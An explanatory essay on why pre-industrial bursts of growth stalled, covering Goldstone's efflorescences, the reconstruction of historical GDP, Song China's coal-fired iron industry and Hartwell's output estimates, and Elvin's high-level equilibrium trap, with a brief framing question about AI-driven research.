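# Why pre-industrial bursts of innovation stalled, and whether AI-driven innovation could stall too

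## What an efflorescence is and how historians measure one

An efflorescence is a period in a pre-industrial economy, usually lasting several generations, when population, living standards and technology advance together and then level off or decline. The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone gave the word this meaning in 2002. Song China, the Islamic world under the Abbasid caliphs and Renaissance Italy each had such a period. None of the three led to the kind of growth that Britain, and then other countries, have had since about 1800, and historians still disagree about why. AI systems have now begun to do research, including research on AI itself, and it is uncertain whether the resulting rise in discovery will sustain itself or stall as the earlier ones did.

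### Goldstone's concept

Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, defines an efflorescence as the opposite of a crisis, "a relatively sharp, often unexpected upturn" in which states expand, institutions form, trade widens and new techniques come into use. The economist Brad DeLong quotes the definition at length in *Malthusian History Not Static*. Goldstone's examples include medieval Europe, golden-age Holland and Qing China, where population, incomes and towns grew and techniques improved without producing an industrial society. Many economic historians had held that economies before the Industrial Revolution grew slowly or not at all, with occasional crises. Under Goldstone's definition, the new arrangements then settle into an "inertial state" in which invention slows or ceases, elites defend the social order that serves them, and the pressure of population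 on land returns. Such an ending is a stall, whether output then collapses, declines for centuries or stays high without further gains.

Goldstone's list of efflorescences includes eighteenth-century England. On the evidence available in 1750, England was one more efflorescence, and only later events distinguished it from the others.

Goldstone (2020) argues in *Urbanization, Citizenship, and Economic Growth in the Long Run* that between 300 BC and 1750 AD, incomes in the richest societies repeatedly rose towards about $1,900 per head, then levelled off without passing it. The figure is in 1990 international dollars, each of which buys what a dollar bought in the United States in 1990.

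An efflorescence takes a society beyond the level that a recovery would restore. The classicist Josiah Ober draws this distinction for ancient Greece in *Economic Development in Antiquity* (2022). Population and consumption fell steeply after the Mycenaean civilisation collapsed around 1200 BCE, and both had recovered by about 800 BCE. Ober counts only the next 500 years as efflorescence, when consumption per head roughly doubled and the population of the Greek city-states grew at least tenfold. Europe after the Black Death of 1348 does not meet Goldstone's definition, which requires population and incomes to rise together. Survivors had more land each and their incomes rose, but population was falling.

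Sustained growth is a rise in output per head that continues over generations because innovation keeps producing further innovation. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, adds that the innovation has to be broad, covering energy, materials, transport, industrial processes and the organisation of production and government. A jump in the output of iron or cotton would not qualify. Sustained growth is also about ten times faster than the growth Ober estimates for Greece, which was around 0.15% a year, a rate at which income takes some 460 years to double. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, puts growth after the Industrial Revolution at 1.5% a year or more, which doubles income in under fifty years. Mokyr also shows that the faster rate must be recent. British income per head was about $4,100 in 1890.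 If it had grown at 1.4% a year for the previous three centuries, it would have been $61 in 1590, far too little to live on.

The concept is loosely defined. In *Economic Development in Antiquity*, a set of comments on Ober's paper, the political scientist Jonathan Rodden (2022) objected that 500 years of Greek growth fit poorly with a definition under which an efflorescence lasts about three generations. In Ober's account, foreign conquest ended the Greek efflorescence, whereas Goldstone's model would lead one to expect decay from within. Rodden also asked whether scholars have anything close to a consensus on which episodes count. Without a fixed list, any comparison is difficult because historians can choose the cases that suit the cause they favour.

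### The three eras

The Song dynasty ruled China from 960 to 1279, though it lost the north, including its capital Kaifeng, in 1127. Kaifeng had about a million inhabitants around 1100. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, judge that the region around Kaifeng was the richest in Eurasia in the eleventh century. Edwards (2013), in *Economic Revolution*, goes further and sees the start of an economic revolution in Song China, though a slow, pre-modern one that did not rest on science.

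The Islamic Golden Age lasted from about 750, when the Abbasid dynasty took over the caliphate, to 1258, when a Mongol army sacked Baghdad. Baghdad had about 1.2 million inhabitants around the year 1000, according to estimates collected by Goldstone. Scholars from Spain to Central Asia wrote in Arabic on mathematics, astronomy, medicine and optics.

Renaissance Italy, from about 1300 to 1600, refers mainly to the city-states of the north and centre, such as Venice, Florence and Genoa, which led Europe in trade and banking. In Goldstone's table of Paolo Malanima's estimates, income per head there fell from about $1,870 in 1450 to $1,340 in 1600. The 1450 figure is high partly because a century of plague had reduced the population, leaving more land per person.

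### How historians reconstruct GDP per head

GDP per head is the value of all goods and services produced in a year divided by population. No medieval government compiled it. Angus Maddison published the first worldwide set of estimates in 2001, and Broadberry and Zhai say it contained a large amount of guesswork. Many early figures were at or near $400 a year, roughly a dollar a day, on the assumption that most people lived at bare subsistence beneath a small rich elite. Historians have since gone back to archival records, including poll-tax returns, customs accounts, farm accounts, tithe files and inventories of dead people's goods.

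For Britain and Holland enough of this material survives for historians to add up output sector by sector. For Italy and several other countries they take a short cut, which starts from food. They estimate how much farm produce each person consumed (*c*) from prices and income:

ln *c* = α₀ + α₁ ln(*P*ₐ/*P*) + α₂ ln(*P*ₙ/*P*) + β ln *y*

*P*ₐ/*P* is the price of food relative to prices in general, *P*ₙ/*P* is the relative price of everything else, and *y* is real income, which historians estimate from wages. The coefficients α₁, α₂ and β measure how strongly consumption responds to each. Historians take their values from later periods and from poor countries in recent times, and the three must sum to zero. They then multiply *c* by population and correct for food imports and exports to get farm output. Finally, they scale farm output up to the whole economy, using the share of people living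 in towns to approximate the share of output from outside farming.

A made-up case shows how much the estimate depends on that last step. If farm output is 80 and towns hold 20% of the population, total output is estimated at 80 ÷ 0.8, or 100. But if the true non-farm share was 25%, total output was about 107. Having many weavers in villages or many farmers in towns can easily cause an error of that size, and the better studies make some allowance for both.

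Chinese estimates are built from output data, decade by decade, with gaps between dynasties. They have a particular weakness in comparisons of China's leading region with Italy or the Netherlands. The series for the leading region is mostly the series for the whole empire multiplied by a constant, which comes from the Yangzi Delta being about 75% richer than the Chinese average around 1820. The figure of roughly $1,700 for the leading region in 1050 therefore depends on a ratio from nearly eight centuries later. A separate estimate for the Kaifeng region is broadly consistent with that figure and gives it some support.

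Some historians reject attempts to express pre-industrial output in modern dollars. Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien, whose criticism Goldstone reports, regard the conversion of medieval Chinese output into 1990 dollars as a fiction that conveys no useful information. Wages and heights are also imperfect measures. Records of daily wages seldom show how many days people worked or what else their families earned. Average heights in northern Europe changed by only a few centimetres over centuries in which pre-industrial incomes are usually estimated to have varied by a factor of three.

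Goldstone answers that scholars working on different continents, with different data, keep finding the same ceiling, but their findings are less independent than this suggests. His Greek figure takes the lowest incomes estimated elsewhere as the starting level for Greece, then applies Ober's finding that income doubled. The Chinese figure incorporates the ratio from the 1820s. Estimates of change over time within one region are more reliable, particularly when physical remains support them, as the growing size of houses does in Greece. A gap of a tenth between Song China and Renaissance Italy means little, but it is harder to attribute to method a fall of more than a quarter in Italian incomes between 1450 and 1600.

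### Growth accounting

Incomes can stand still for two quite different reasons: nobody is innovating, or something else is eating up the gains. To tell these apart, Broadberry and Zhai use growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per head into the contributions of its inputs and a remainder:

Δ*y*/*y* = α(Δ*k*/*k*) + γ(Δ*h*/*h*) + θ(Δ*r*/*r*) + Δ*A*/*A*

The left side is the growth rate of output per head. The right side has the growth rates of fixed capital per head (*k*), skill per head (*h*) and farmland per head (*r*), each with a weight that reflects its share in the costs of production. For Britain before the 1830s, the authors give each of these a weight of 20% and labour the other 40%. The final term is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that more capital, skill and land do not explain.

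Suppose capital and skill per head stay constant while population grows faster than farmers can clear new fields, so that land per head falls by 0.5% a year. With a weight of 20%, this takes 0.1% a year off income. Suppose also that better seed, tools and organisation raise TFP by 0.1% a year. Then:

0.20 × (−0.5%) + 0.1% = 0

After a century, each person has about 40% less land and the economy is about 10% more efficient, but income per person is the same as at the start, even though innovation never stopped. Broadberry and Zhai find a similar pattern in Northern Song China, where TFP grew while rapid population growth put downward pressure on income per person.

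TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it includes the errors in all the other estimates. A rate of 0.1% a year amounts to about 10% over a century, so a 10% error in GDP per head at either end of the century could erase that growth or double it. The Chinese inputs are also rough, because the number of book titles is used as a proxy for skill and the preferred capital series assumes a constant ratio of capital to output. A long run of negative or positive TFP growth is worth attention, but the exact rate in any one period is not very reliable.

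### Wider markets and useful knowledge

TFP also covers more than invention. Broadberry and Zhai count new markets, new ways of organising work and the move of labour out of farming as innovation. Some of this is Smithian growth, named after Adam Smith, which comes from wider markets and specialisation without any change in technique. If a hill district that grows poor wheat can sell wine and buy wheat from the plain, both districts produce more with the same land and tools. Peace, sound money, credit and enforceable contracts all extend such trade. Mokyr argues that Smithian growth accounts for most growth before 1750, including the wealth of the medieval Italian cities, and that it can continue for decades or even centuries. But the gains stop growing once every district makes what it makes best, and a war that closes the roads can reverse them. Mokyr concedes that trade and technique are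 hard to separate, since better ships widen markets.

Growth without that limit needs a continuing supply of new techniques. Mokyr explains why the supply used to run out by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is a set of instructions, like a recipe, for making or doing something. People invent it, as engineers invented the diesel engine. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of how nature works. People discover it, as astronomers discovered Neptune. A technique's epistemic base is the propositional knowledge that explains why it works. In the extreme case, the base is only the fact that the technique works.

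Food preservation was close to that extreme. In 1795 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert had the idea of cooking food and sealing it in airtight glass containers. He believed the keys were keeping out air and applying heat in a water bath, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Father of Canning Knew His Process Worked, But Not Why It Worked*. The French navy tried the method successfully in about 1806. Trafton (2011), in *More than 100 years ago, 2 pioneering scientists...*, reports that for nearly fifty years nobody could say for certain why it worked, until Louis Pasteur showed that microorganisms spoil food and that heat kills them.

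Canning did improve in the meantime. Peter Durand proposed tin-plated cans in 1812, and within two years the Royal Navy was eating canned soup. But canners could not work out in advance how long to heat a new food, or at what temperature, because that depends on which organisms have to die. Mokyr compares the epistemic base to a fixed factor in production, like a field of fixed size. While it stays the same, each round of tinkering tends to yield less than the last, and improvement may reach an upper limit. A wider base makes improvement easier and helps people avoid hopeless projects such as turning lead into gold. The base can be useful even where it is wrong. People drained swamps to get rid of the "bad air" that they blamed for malaria, and the draining helped.

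A narrow base also makes a good technique harder to defend. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper for the economics prize that Mokyr shared, gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis. In the nineteenth century, he saw that fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not show why, which may have delayed acceptance of the practice. The same paper suggests that AI could strengthen the exchange between the two kinds of knowledge and so help both grow faster.

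### Proposed causes of a stall

Mokyr's account belongs to the first of three families of explanation, which concerns knowledge. In another version, Goldstone (2010) argues in *The Divergence of Cultures* that rulers across most of Eurasia restored order after the upheavals of the seventeenth century by reinforcing the authority of classical and religious texts, and that scholars overturned that authority only in parts of Europe. Institutional explanations focus on who could profit from a new technique and who could block it, and therefore on property rights, guilds, officials and rulers. The third family concerns resources and the cost of labour. E. A. Wrigley argues that economies running on muscle, wind and water had a fixed energy budget, and other historians argue that machines did not pay where the workers they would replace were cheap. A fourth possibility is that an external shock,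 such as conquest, plague, a change of climate or the loss of a trade route, ended an efflorescence that had no internal weakness.

Almost any of these explanations can be made to fit after the event. Goldstone complains that historians start from the known outcome, find some earlier difference between Europe and Asia, and construct a story to connect the two. For example, rivalry between European states is often said to have spurred progress. Goldstone remarks that if China had industrialised first, historians would use the same rivalry to explain how war and taxes ruined Europe.

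Two questions give some protection against this in every case: did the proposed cause come before the stall, and was it absent where growth continued? If a ruler banned new ideas after invention had slowed, the ban may be a symptom of the stall. Eighteenth-century Britain kept growing under the highest taxes known up to that time, so heavy taxation can have stopped growth elsewhere only in combination with something that Britain escaped.

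## Song China's iron and coal industry

The iron industry looks more like the beginning of an industrial revolution than any other part of the Song economy. In the late eleventh century, ironworks in northern China burned coal, more than 600 years before an English ironmaster did so at a profit. They supplied government mints, the capital at Kaifeng, and an army that had grown to more than a million men. In 1126–27 the Jurchens, a people from Manchuria, conquered the north, and two of the main iron districts later disappeared from the written record. Historians disagree about how large the industry was, what drove its growth and how much of it survived.

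### Furnaces and fuel

A blast furnace is a tall shaft that workers fill with ore and fuel from the top while bellows blow air in near the bottom. Molten pig iron runs out at the base. Foundries can cast it into pots or coins, but it is brittle. Ironworkers have to burn most of the carbon out of pig iron to make wrought iron, which a smith can hammer into nails and blades. China had blast furnaces by the third century BC, while Europe had them only from the twelfth century AD, according to the historian Donald Wagner's *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*.

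Some Song furnaces were very large. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, describes one near Handan in Hebei that is six metres high and still standing. Elsewhere ironworkers dug the shaft into a hillside, so the ground held up the walls and kept in the heat. Many works used water wheels to drive the bellows. Wagner dates the last major advances in Chinese blast furnace design to this period.

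Furnaces had traditionally burned charcoal. A well-managed forest can supply charcoal indefinitely, but each hectare yields only a limited amount a year, and by the eleventh century northern China was short of wood even for heating. Iron production grew in the forests of the south, and ironmasters in the north turned to coal. The poet and official Su Shi described the change at Xuzhou, where a search party found coal in the winter of 1078–79. He wrote that a woman had offered her body for half a bundle of damp firewood the winter before and no one had accepted, but that smelters now burned coal in a stinking blast of air and the chestnut forests could recover.

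Iron objects from the period support the poem. Coal contains sulphur, some of which passes into the iron, and many Song artefacts have high sulphur levels. In 39 iron coins, sulphur made up between 0.15% and 2.05% of the metal, and Wagner considers even the lowest figure remarkable.

Radiocarbon dating gives more direct evidence, because iron takes up carbon from the fuel. Charcoal from a tree felled in 1078 still contains most of its carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate. Coal is so old that it has none left. Three cast-iron objects from the Song and from the Yuan, the Mongol dynasty that followed, gave radiocarbon ages of 11,540, 12,400 and 13,840 years. These are far older than the objects themselves, so coal must have supplied much of their carbon. Qiu Shihua and Cai Lianzhen, who published the dates in 1986, calculated a mixture of 70% coal and 30% charcoal.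 The carbon from coal could have entered after smelting, when a foundry remelted the pig iron to cast it. Wagner thinks it more likely entered in the blast furnace, because remelting takes far less fuel and small foundries had less reason to give up charcoal.

### The sulphur problem

Coal, unlike charcoal, could spoil the iron with sulphur. Wrought iron with as little as 0.1% sulphur is almost unusable. Limestone in the furnace draws sulphur off into the slag, but only if the furnace is very hot and the blast strong. Coke, which is coal baked to drive off tar and gas, burns more cleanly than raw coal, and Wagner thinks it was the usual fuel in Song furnaces that did not burn charcoal. But coke needs nearly twice as much air, which may be why Song ironmasters adopted water power.

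Wagner doubts that their light water wheels could produce the heat needed to remove sulphur, though he calls this a guess until someone analyses the slag. If he is right, iron smelted with coal was good for cast goods such as pots, salt pans and coins, but makers of blades and nails still needed charcoal. Su Shi, however, claimed that the Xuzhou works used coal to make superb weapons.

Britain later went through the same stage. In 1709 Abraham Darby, at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire, became the first ironmaster in the West to smelt profitably with coke, by selling cast-iron pots. In 1744 a Swedish royal commission doubted that anyone could overcome the "great enmity between iron and sulphur". Coalbrookdale supplied pig iron for making wrought iron only after a steam engine had increased the water power for its bellows. In Mokyr's terms, Britain's epistemic base was thin too, so a thin base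 alone cannot explain why British ironmakers solved the sulphur problem and Song ironmakers, as far as anyone knows, did not.

### The army, the mints and Kaifeng

Deng and Zheng argue in *Economic restructuring and demographic growth* (2015) that the state's needs drove the growth of the whole Song economy. Hostile neighbours threatened the northern border, and the army grew from 378,000 men in 976 to 1,259,000 in 1048. Its soldiers were paid professionals, and the army consumed 70–80% of government revenue. To cover its deficits, the government raised its annual issue of bronze coins from 500 million in 980 to about 5 billion in 1080. It also collected more of its taxes in cash and ran monopolies in salt, tea and wine.

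The mints needed metal, soldiers spent their pay, and taxpayers had to earn coins. According to Deng and Zheng, people moved into crafts, trade and cash crops, which paid better than grain, and the extra income supported population growth from 33 million in 989 to 108 million in 1100. Many historians had credited this growth to a quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, but Deng and Zheng argue that abundant cheap food would have lowered the price of rice, which rose about fivefold.

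Two mints that opened at Xuzhou in 1083 and 1084 to cast iron coins needed 4,680 tons of iron a year, according to the historian Robert Hartwell's *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise* (1966). Kaifeng's arsenals and workshops took more. Private customers mattered too, including farmers in Shandong who bought tools from the foundries at Liguo, near Xuzhou. Liguo's iron reached as far as Korea.

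### Hartwell's estimates

No surviving document gives the total output of iron, so historians have to infer it from the government's iron receipts. Hartwell (1962), in *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries*, used two lists of these receipts, one from 1078 and one undated but from the preceding two decades. He concluded that the 1078 list covered works under official supervision and that the undated list covered private ones. Earlier writers had assumed that both lists recorded the same iron, but Hartwell noticed that the regional figures were too different for that. For one southern region, the 1078 list recorded a third of a ton and the undated list over 203 tons.

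He then assumed that the receipts were a 10% tax and multiplied them by ten. The supervised works came to 35,638 tons, to which he added 2,166 tons for works with missing figures. The private works came to 36,787 tons:

(35,638 + 2,166) + 36,787 = 74,591 tons

These are short tons of 2,000 pounds, so the total is about 68,000 tonnes. Hartwell added that untaxed smelters, such as those attached to mints, shipyards and army units, might have produced an equal amount.

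He checked the 10% rate against figures from Xuzhou, where officials expected 2,340 tons of iron for coinage in 1084. Receipts in 1078 had been 206 tons, a little under a tenth of that. But the 2,340 tons was for only one of the two mints. Together the mints needed nearly 23 times the 1078 receipts, so either the records were incomplete, output was rising very fast, or the tenfold multiplier was wrong.

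Hartwell decided that the records were incomplete, and his revisions helped to raise his estimate for 1078 to 125,000 tons, or about 115,000 tonnes. At Liguo, for example, receipts multiplied by ten gave 2,002 tons. He replaced this figure with a calculation based on Su Shi's report that Liguo had 36 smelters with over 100 workers each. At the productivity of early twentieth-century Chinese ironworkers, 100 men could make 500 tonnes a year. A small furnace could make 150 tonnes and a large one 420. Hartwell averaged the three figures and multiplied by 36 to get 14,280 short tons, seven times the original number. The average is hard to interpret, because he believed that Liguo probably used large furnaces.

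Wagner finds the total of 125,000 tons credible but the method "seriously flawed", as the Japanese historian Yoshida Mitsukuni had argued in 1966. The estimate depends heavily on the share of output the state took. The 1078 list adds up to about 3,300 tonnes, so the supervised works made 33,000 tonnes if the state took a tenth, but 16,500 if it took a fifth, as Deng and Zheng hold. Deng (2013), in *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127*, lists estimates of national output from 10,000 tonnes up to Hartwell's figure, including one of about 70,000 by two Chinese historians. Deng also reports that Wagner later judged Hartwell's figures to be of the right order of magnitude, which still allows for a large error.

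The growth rate is just as uncertain. Deng and Zheng calculate that government procurement of iron grew by 2% a year, from about 3,400 tonnes in 997 to 17,100 in 1077–78. Yet Deng puts actual state receipts in 1078 at 3,400 tonnes. The 1077–78 procurement figure appears to be receipts multiplied by five, while the 997 figure appears to be receipts alone. If so, the government took in about as much iron in 1078 as in 997.

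The case for an expansion therefore rests on other evidence: the new furnaces, the spread of coal, the growth of ironmaking in the south and the demands of the mints. Prices add a little support, because iron roughly held its price against silk even though its traditional fuel was running out. By Deng's figures, the amount of iron that a measure of rice would buy rose 3.5 times between 997 and 1080, while the amount of silk it would buy rose about fourfold over a slightly longer period. Rice had become expensive, so these figures do not show that iron had become cheap.

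The records are more reliable on where the supervised works were. Two neighbouring prefectures north of Kaifeng, Cizhou and Xingzhou, supplied over 75% of the iron delivered to the state under quotas. This share is the same whether the true multiplier was five or ten, as long as it was the same everywhere. The share excludes private works. With those included, the two prefectures' main smelting centres account for a little over a third of Hartwell's 1962 total.

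### The fall of Kaifeng and after

According to Deng, the Song government gave the Jurchens 5 million taels of gold and 50 million taels of silver in 1126 (a tael is about 37 grams). By the end of 1127 its treasury was empty, two emperors were prisoners and the Jurchens' Jin dynasty held the north. The ironworks at Cizhou, Xingzhou and Xuzhou were in the lost territory and could no longer sell to the Song army, the Song mints or the arsenals that had served the court at Kaifeng.

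The rest of the decline took much longer. *Efflorescence in Tang-Song China* (Xu, 2010) summarises Hartwell's 1967 account. The Yellow River changed course at the end of the twelfth century, in a region whose trade depended on water transport. Jurchen and then Mongol economic policy also did damage. Hartwell dated the loss of Kaifeng as the main market to the Mongol invasion of 1233, more than a century after the Jurchen conquest.

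Later records contain little trace of the old iron centres. Hartwell estimated that Wu'an, in Cizhou, made 12,812 tons of iron in 1078. By the eighteenth century, the only trace of the industry there was a stone tablet stating that the local rock would yield iron. Hartwell found no mention of the Liguo mines in Chinese sources between 1126 and 1883.

### Did conquest destroy the industry?

If conquest ended a healthy industry, output should have been steady or rising until 1126. The evidence stops too early to show this, since the last general survey of mining that Hartwell lists dates from 1078. He estimated output in 1064–67 at 90,400 tons, well above his original total for 1078. Both totals include the same list of private works, so the whole difference comes from the supervised works, whose output would have dropped by nearly 30% in little more than a decade. This could reflect an earlier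 decline, but gaps in the 1078 returns are a more likely explanation, because at least eight of the 35 entries have no figures. The new mints at Xuzhou also suggest that officials in the 1080s expected plenty of iron.

Deng and Zheng's argument implies that the industry was fragile even while it grew, because it relied on a government that spent more than it could afford. Deng adds that the economy was restructured only under pressure from three nomadic peoples, which he takes as a sign that Chinese society lacked its own impetus for change. The timing fits, and an invasion that removed the government would also end its orders for iron.

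But Deng and Zheng also estimate that government spending fell from 18% of total demand in 1021 to 6% in 1086, while the economy grew. These percentages are rough, because Deng and Zheng derive total income from tax receipts and assumed tax rates, and iron surely depended on the state more than most goods did. Even so, about half of Hartwell's 1962 total came from private works. The Jin state also needed weapons, so the conquest changed who bought military iron in the north but didn't end the demand for it.

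Archaeology suggests that some production moved and some continued. At Acheng in Manchuria, surveyors found a very large mine from the Jin period, housing for about 1,000 workers and more than 50 smelting sites. Wagner notes that written sources contain almost nothing about Acheng, so the lack of written evidence about Liguo is only a weak sign that work there had stopped. Near Anyang, not far from Cizhou, archaeologists have excavated three large furnaces at a works that they believe operated from the Song to the Ming dynasty (1368–1644).

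Wagner sees no reason to think that the Chinese forgot how to make coke after the Song, as some historians have suggested, because traditional coke-making was still in use in the early twentieth century. He also judges that China's iron industry was the world's largest and most efficient around 1600.

No reliable series of national output exists for the Jin, Yuan or Ming. Hartwell estimated Yuan output from tax records, but he used the same method as for 1078, so the same doubts apply. Xu notes that historians still debate whether the iron industry declined after the Song. Estimates for 1078 range from 10,000 to 114,000 tonnes, so nobody can say how far output fell, or be sure that it fell across China as a whole. The evidence for decline is much better for the ironworks that had supplied Kaifeng, where the most likely causes are war and the loss of that market.

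Conquest is a weaker explanation for why furnace design stopped advancing, because later dynasties had long periods of peace in which ironmasters could have resumed the work. Wagner, drawing on a German traveller's account, describes a nineteenth-century furnace in Hunan that was six metres high and of a type known from the Song. It apparently burned raw coal, and three men worked its bellows by hand. Labour may have been too cheap for machinery to be profitable, as Mark Elvin proposed in his model of a high-level equilibrium trap.

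## Cheap labour and labour-saving machines in China

Cheap labour could also explain why the Chinese did not adapt an early hemp-spinning machine to cotton. In a treatise on farming from 1313, an official named Wang Zhen described a large frame that twisted hemp thread on many spindles at once and that a water wheel could drive. By 1769, when Richard Arkwright patented the English cotton-spinning machine later known as the water frame, cotton had long since replaced hemp as the everyday cloth of China, but Chinese households still spun it by hand.

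Part of the reason is mechanical. Hemp fibres are long, and workers joined them end to end before spinning, so the machine only had to twist them. Cotton fibres are a few centimetres long, and a spinner has to draw them out evenly while twisting them. Adapting the hemp machine to cotton would have taken another invention, which English inventors made in the 1760s. The historian Mark Elvin asked why nobody in China had made it, even though so many people there wore cotton, and looked for the answer in what an inventor stood to gain.

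### Elvin's model

Elvin (1973), in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past*, argued that China was in a high-level equilibrium trap. The level was high because late imperial China had productive farms, busy markets and considerable scientific knowledge, and it kept adopting inventions such as windmills, hothouses and spectacles. But in Elvin's view these advances only just kept up with population growth and the depletion of resources, so income per head did not rise.

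The model assumes a fixed area of farmland and a fixed set of techniques. Farmers can still improve what Elvin called their practice, the way they combine those techniques, for example by manuring more heavily or weeding more often. A better practice produces a surplus of food, but population then grows until the extra people consume it. This cycle repeats until farmers are using the existing techniques as well as anyone can and the harvest only just feeds everyone. There is then no surplus to invest and little demand for anything beyond necessities.

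Elvin drew this as a diagram with labour along the bottom and output up the side. Each practice is a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Better practices have higher curves, and the highest curve shows the most that existing techniques can produce. A straight line from the origin shows the food that a given number of workers needs to survive. The gap between a curve and the line is the surplus, and population stops growing where the two cross. The trap is the point where the line crosses the highest curve.

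As an invented example, suppose a district using the best practice harvests 200 baskets of grain with 100 workers, 260 with 200 workers and 300 with 300 workers, and each worker needs one basket to live. As the number of workers grows, the surplus falls from 100 baskets to 60 and then to zero.

### Several arguments under one name

*The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, a critical essay on Elvin's work, separates several arguments that he grouped together. The first concerns the lack of a surplus. A society that eats its whole harvest cannot pay for new tools and irrigation works, or for the schools and research that lead to inventions.

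Another argument is that labour in China was too cheap for labour-saving machines to be profitable. In a made-up example, a spinning machine replaces three spinners and costs its owner 60 coins a year in repairs, interest and wear. If each spinner earns 30 coins a year, the owner saves 90 coins in wages and gains 30 overall, but if each earns 10, the owner saves only 30 and loses 30 overall. The machine is profitable only if the wage is above 20 coins. Low wages would also make the machine cheaper to build, but they would not reduce the cost of metal or loans by as much. Even if the machine cost only 45 coins a year where spinners earn 10, the owner would lose 15. High wages and cheap coal are a common explanation of why such machines were profitable in Britain.

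This argument holds even if nobody is starving and some surplus remains. It is stronger still for family workshops. An employer dismisses a worker who produces less than the wage, but a farming family has to feed its members anyway, so it gains from any work that brings in some income. Many Chinese households spun and wove as a sideline, often in the slack farming seasons. They could sell thread for less than a workshop with hired spinners would have to charge, and machine-made thread had to compete with that price.

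Elvin also argued, less convincingly, that the Chinese market was too large for one invention to matter. Tens of millions of people already bought cotton cloth through an efficient network of traders, so demand would have had to rise much more in absolute terms than it did in eighteenth-century Britain to strain the old methods. But an inventor who halved the cost of thread could have taken customers from hand spinners without any rise in total demand, and would have had more customers to win in a larger market.

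The way the cotton trade was organised may have mattered more, though it cannot by itself explain the difference between China and Europe. Chinese merchants bought yarn and cloth from many households and did not need to supervise the work. The spinners had no capital, and the merchants who did have it knew little about spinning. A merchant who wanted higher profits could buy from more households. Merchants in parts of Europe expanded in a similar way. They supplied materials to rural families and found it more profitable to take on more families than to pay for larger looms.

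Finally, an old technique can be so refined that a new one cannot compete at first. In the early twentieth century, Chinese boats still carried most goods more cheaply than railways on comparable routes. If later versions of the imaginary spinning machine replaced seven spinners, they would be profitable even at a wage of 10 coins, but somebody would first have to run the early version at a loss. In Britain too, sending goods by rail cost more than sending them by canal for about fifty years after a railway linked Manchester to Liverpool in the 1830s. British railways developed anyway, so an efficient old technique delays a new one only where nobody has a use for its early, expensive version.

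### Objections to the trap

The diagram cannot explain why invention slowed, because Elvin drew it assuming fixed techniques. When farmers reach the highest curve, they have nothing more to gain from better practice, but a new seed or a cheap pump would raise the curve. Nothing in the model makes such an invention less likely at that point than earlier. The critical essay offers an alternative diagram with a series of techniques, each of which farmers gradually refine. A new technique may at first yield less than a well-refined old one, so switching can bring a temporary loss, which a society can absorb as long as it still has a surplus. As population grew, rising food prices would also give producers more reason to look for new methods.

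China probably did have a surplus. The economist Victor Lippit estimated that about 30% of rural output exceeded what the producers needed, and that landlords, moneylenders and the state took most of this surplus through rent, interest and taxes. If he is roughly right, China had money to invest, and the question is why the people who held it spent it on other things.

Kang Chao, an economic historian, doubted that population could ever grow enough to use up the surplus, because that would require a society to share its food almost equally. In the invented district, going from 100 workers to 200 adds 60 baskets to the harvest, but the extra workers eat 100. A landlord who has to pay each worker a basket would stop hiring well before 200, and a surplus would remain. Families who shared their food could keep adding workers beyond that point, so whether the surplus disappeared depends on how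 many people lived on wages and how many on family farms.

China continued to adopt inventions that saved land rather than labour. *Technology innovation in Chinese agriculture* (2009) summarises the historian Li Bozhong's findings on Jiangnan, the rich region around the lower Yangzi. Farmers there began growing rice and then wheat on the same field within a year under the Tang dynasty (618–907), but this became the leading system only in the late Ming. Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), farmers widely adopted oilcake, the residue from pressing oil out of beans or seeds, as a fertiliser. Li also counted the crop varieties recorded in two prefectures and found 46 for the Song, 118 for the Ming and 259 for the Qing. Later records are fuller, which may account for some of the increase.

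Li's evidence counts against the idea that Chinese technique stood still, but it fits the argument about cheap labour fairly well. Where land is scarce and workers are plentiful, people have good reason to seek higher yields from each field and little reason to replace spinners with machines. The improvements also came from farmers' experience rather than controlled experiments, a distinction central to Justin Lin's theory of why Chinese invention fell behind.

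The timing of China's inventions is a harder problem for Elvin's explanation. *Why Was China Trapped in an Agrarian Society?* (Wen 2011) points out that China was most inventive under the Song, when its population was growing fast and northern invaders were taking its land. It argues that invention slowed after the Song, even though land per person rose for long periods. On Wen's account, losing land pushed people into towns, crafts and foreign trade, where new ideas spread more easily, and they returned to farming when land became more plentiful.

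Wen infers the land supply mainly from each dynasty's borders, because he distrusts the records of cultivated land. One standard series gives the late Qing less than half as much farmland as the Sui dynasty, which ruled a far smaller territory around the year 600. But borders are a poor guide too, since much of the territory the Ming and Qing added was thinly populated. In the corrected series that Broadberry and Zhai use, farmland per head for China as a whole was about the same in the 1620s as in the 1120s. That fits neither Wen's argument, which requires crowding to have eased over those five centuries, nor Elvin's, which requires it to have worsened.

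The national average masks a large fall in farmland per head in the Yangzi Delta, the core of Jiangnan and a centre of the cotton industry. The decline there was 0.31% a year between the 1400s and the 1620s, or about half in total. If crowding made labour cheap anywhere under the Ming, it should have done so in the delta.

### Chinese GDP per head, 980–1840

Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, made the first decade-by-decade estimates of Chinese GDP per head going back to the Song. They multiplied cultivated land by grain yields to get farm output, and added series for salt, iron, copper, trade, government and other sectors. The economist Peter Solar noticed that their estimates put government services at an implausible 35% of output in the early fifteenth century. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) replied in a restatement of the paper that their Ming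 records had included spending other than the pay of soldiers and officials. The correction reduced government's share in 1400 to 8.6% and lowered Ming GDP per head by an average of 13.8%, but made little difference to the Song and Qing figures.

The revised series is an index. Setting its 1840 level at $600, in the same 1990 dollars as before, gives these figures:

| Year | GDP per head |
|---|---|
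| 980 | $830 |
| 1020 | $1,020 |
| 1120 | $730 |
| 1400 | $770 |
| 1620 | $810 |
| 1700 | $1,030 |
| 1750 | $730 |
| 1840 | $600 |

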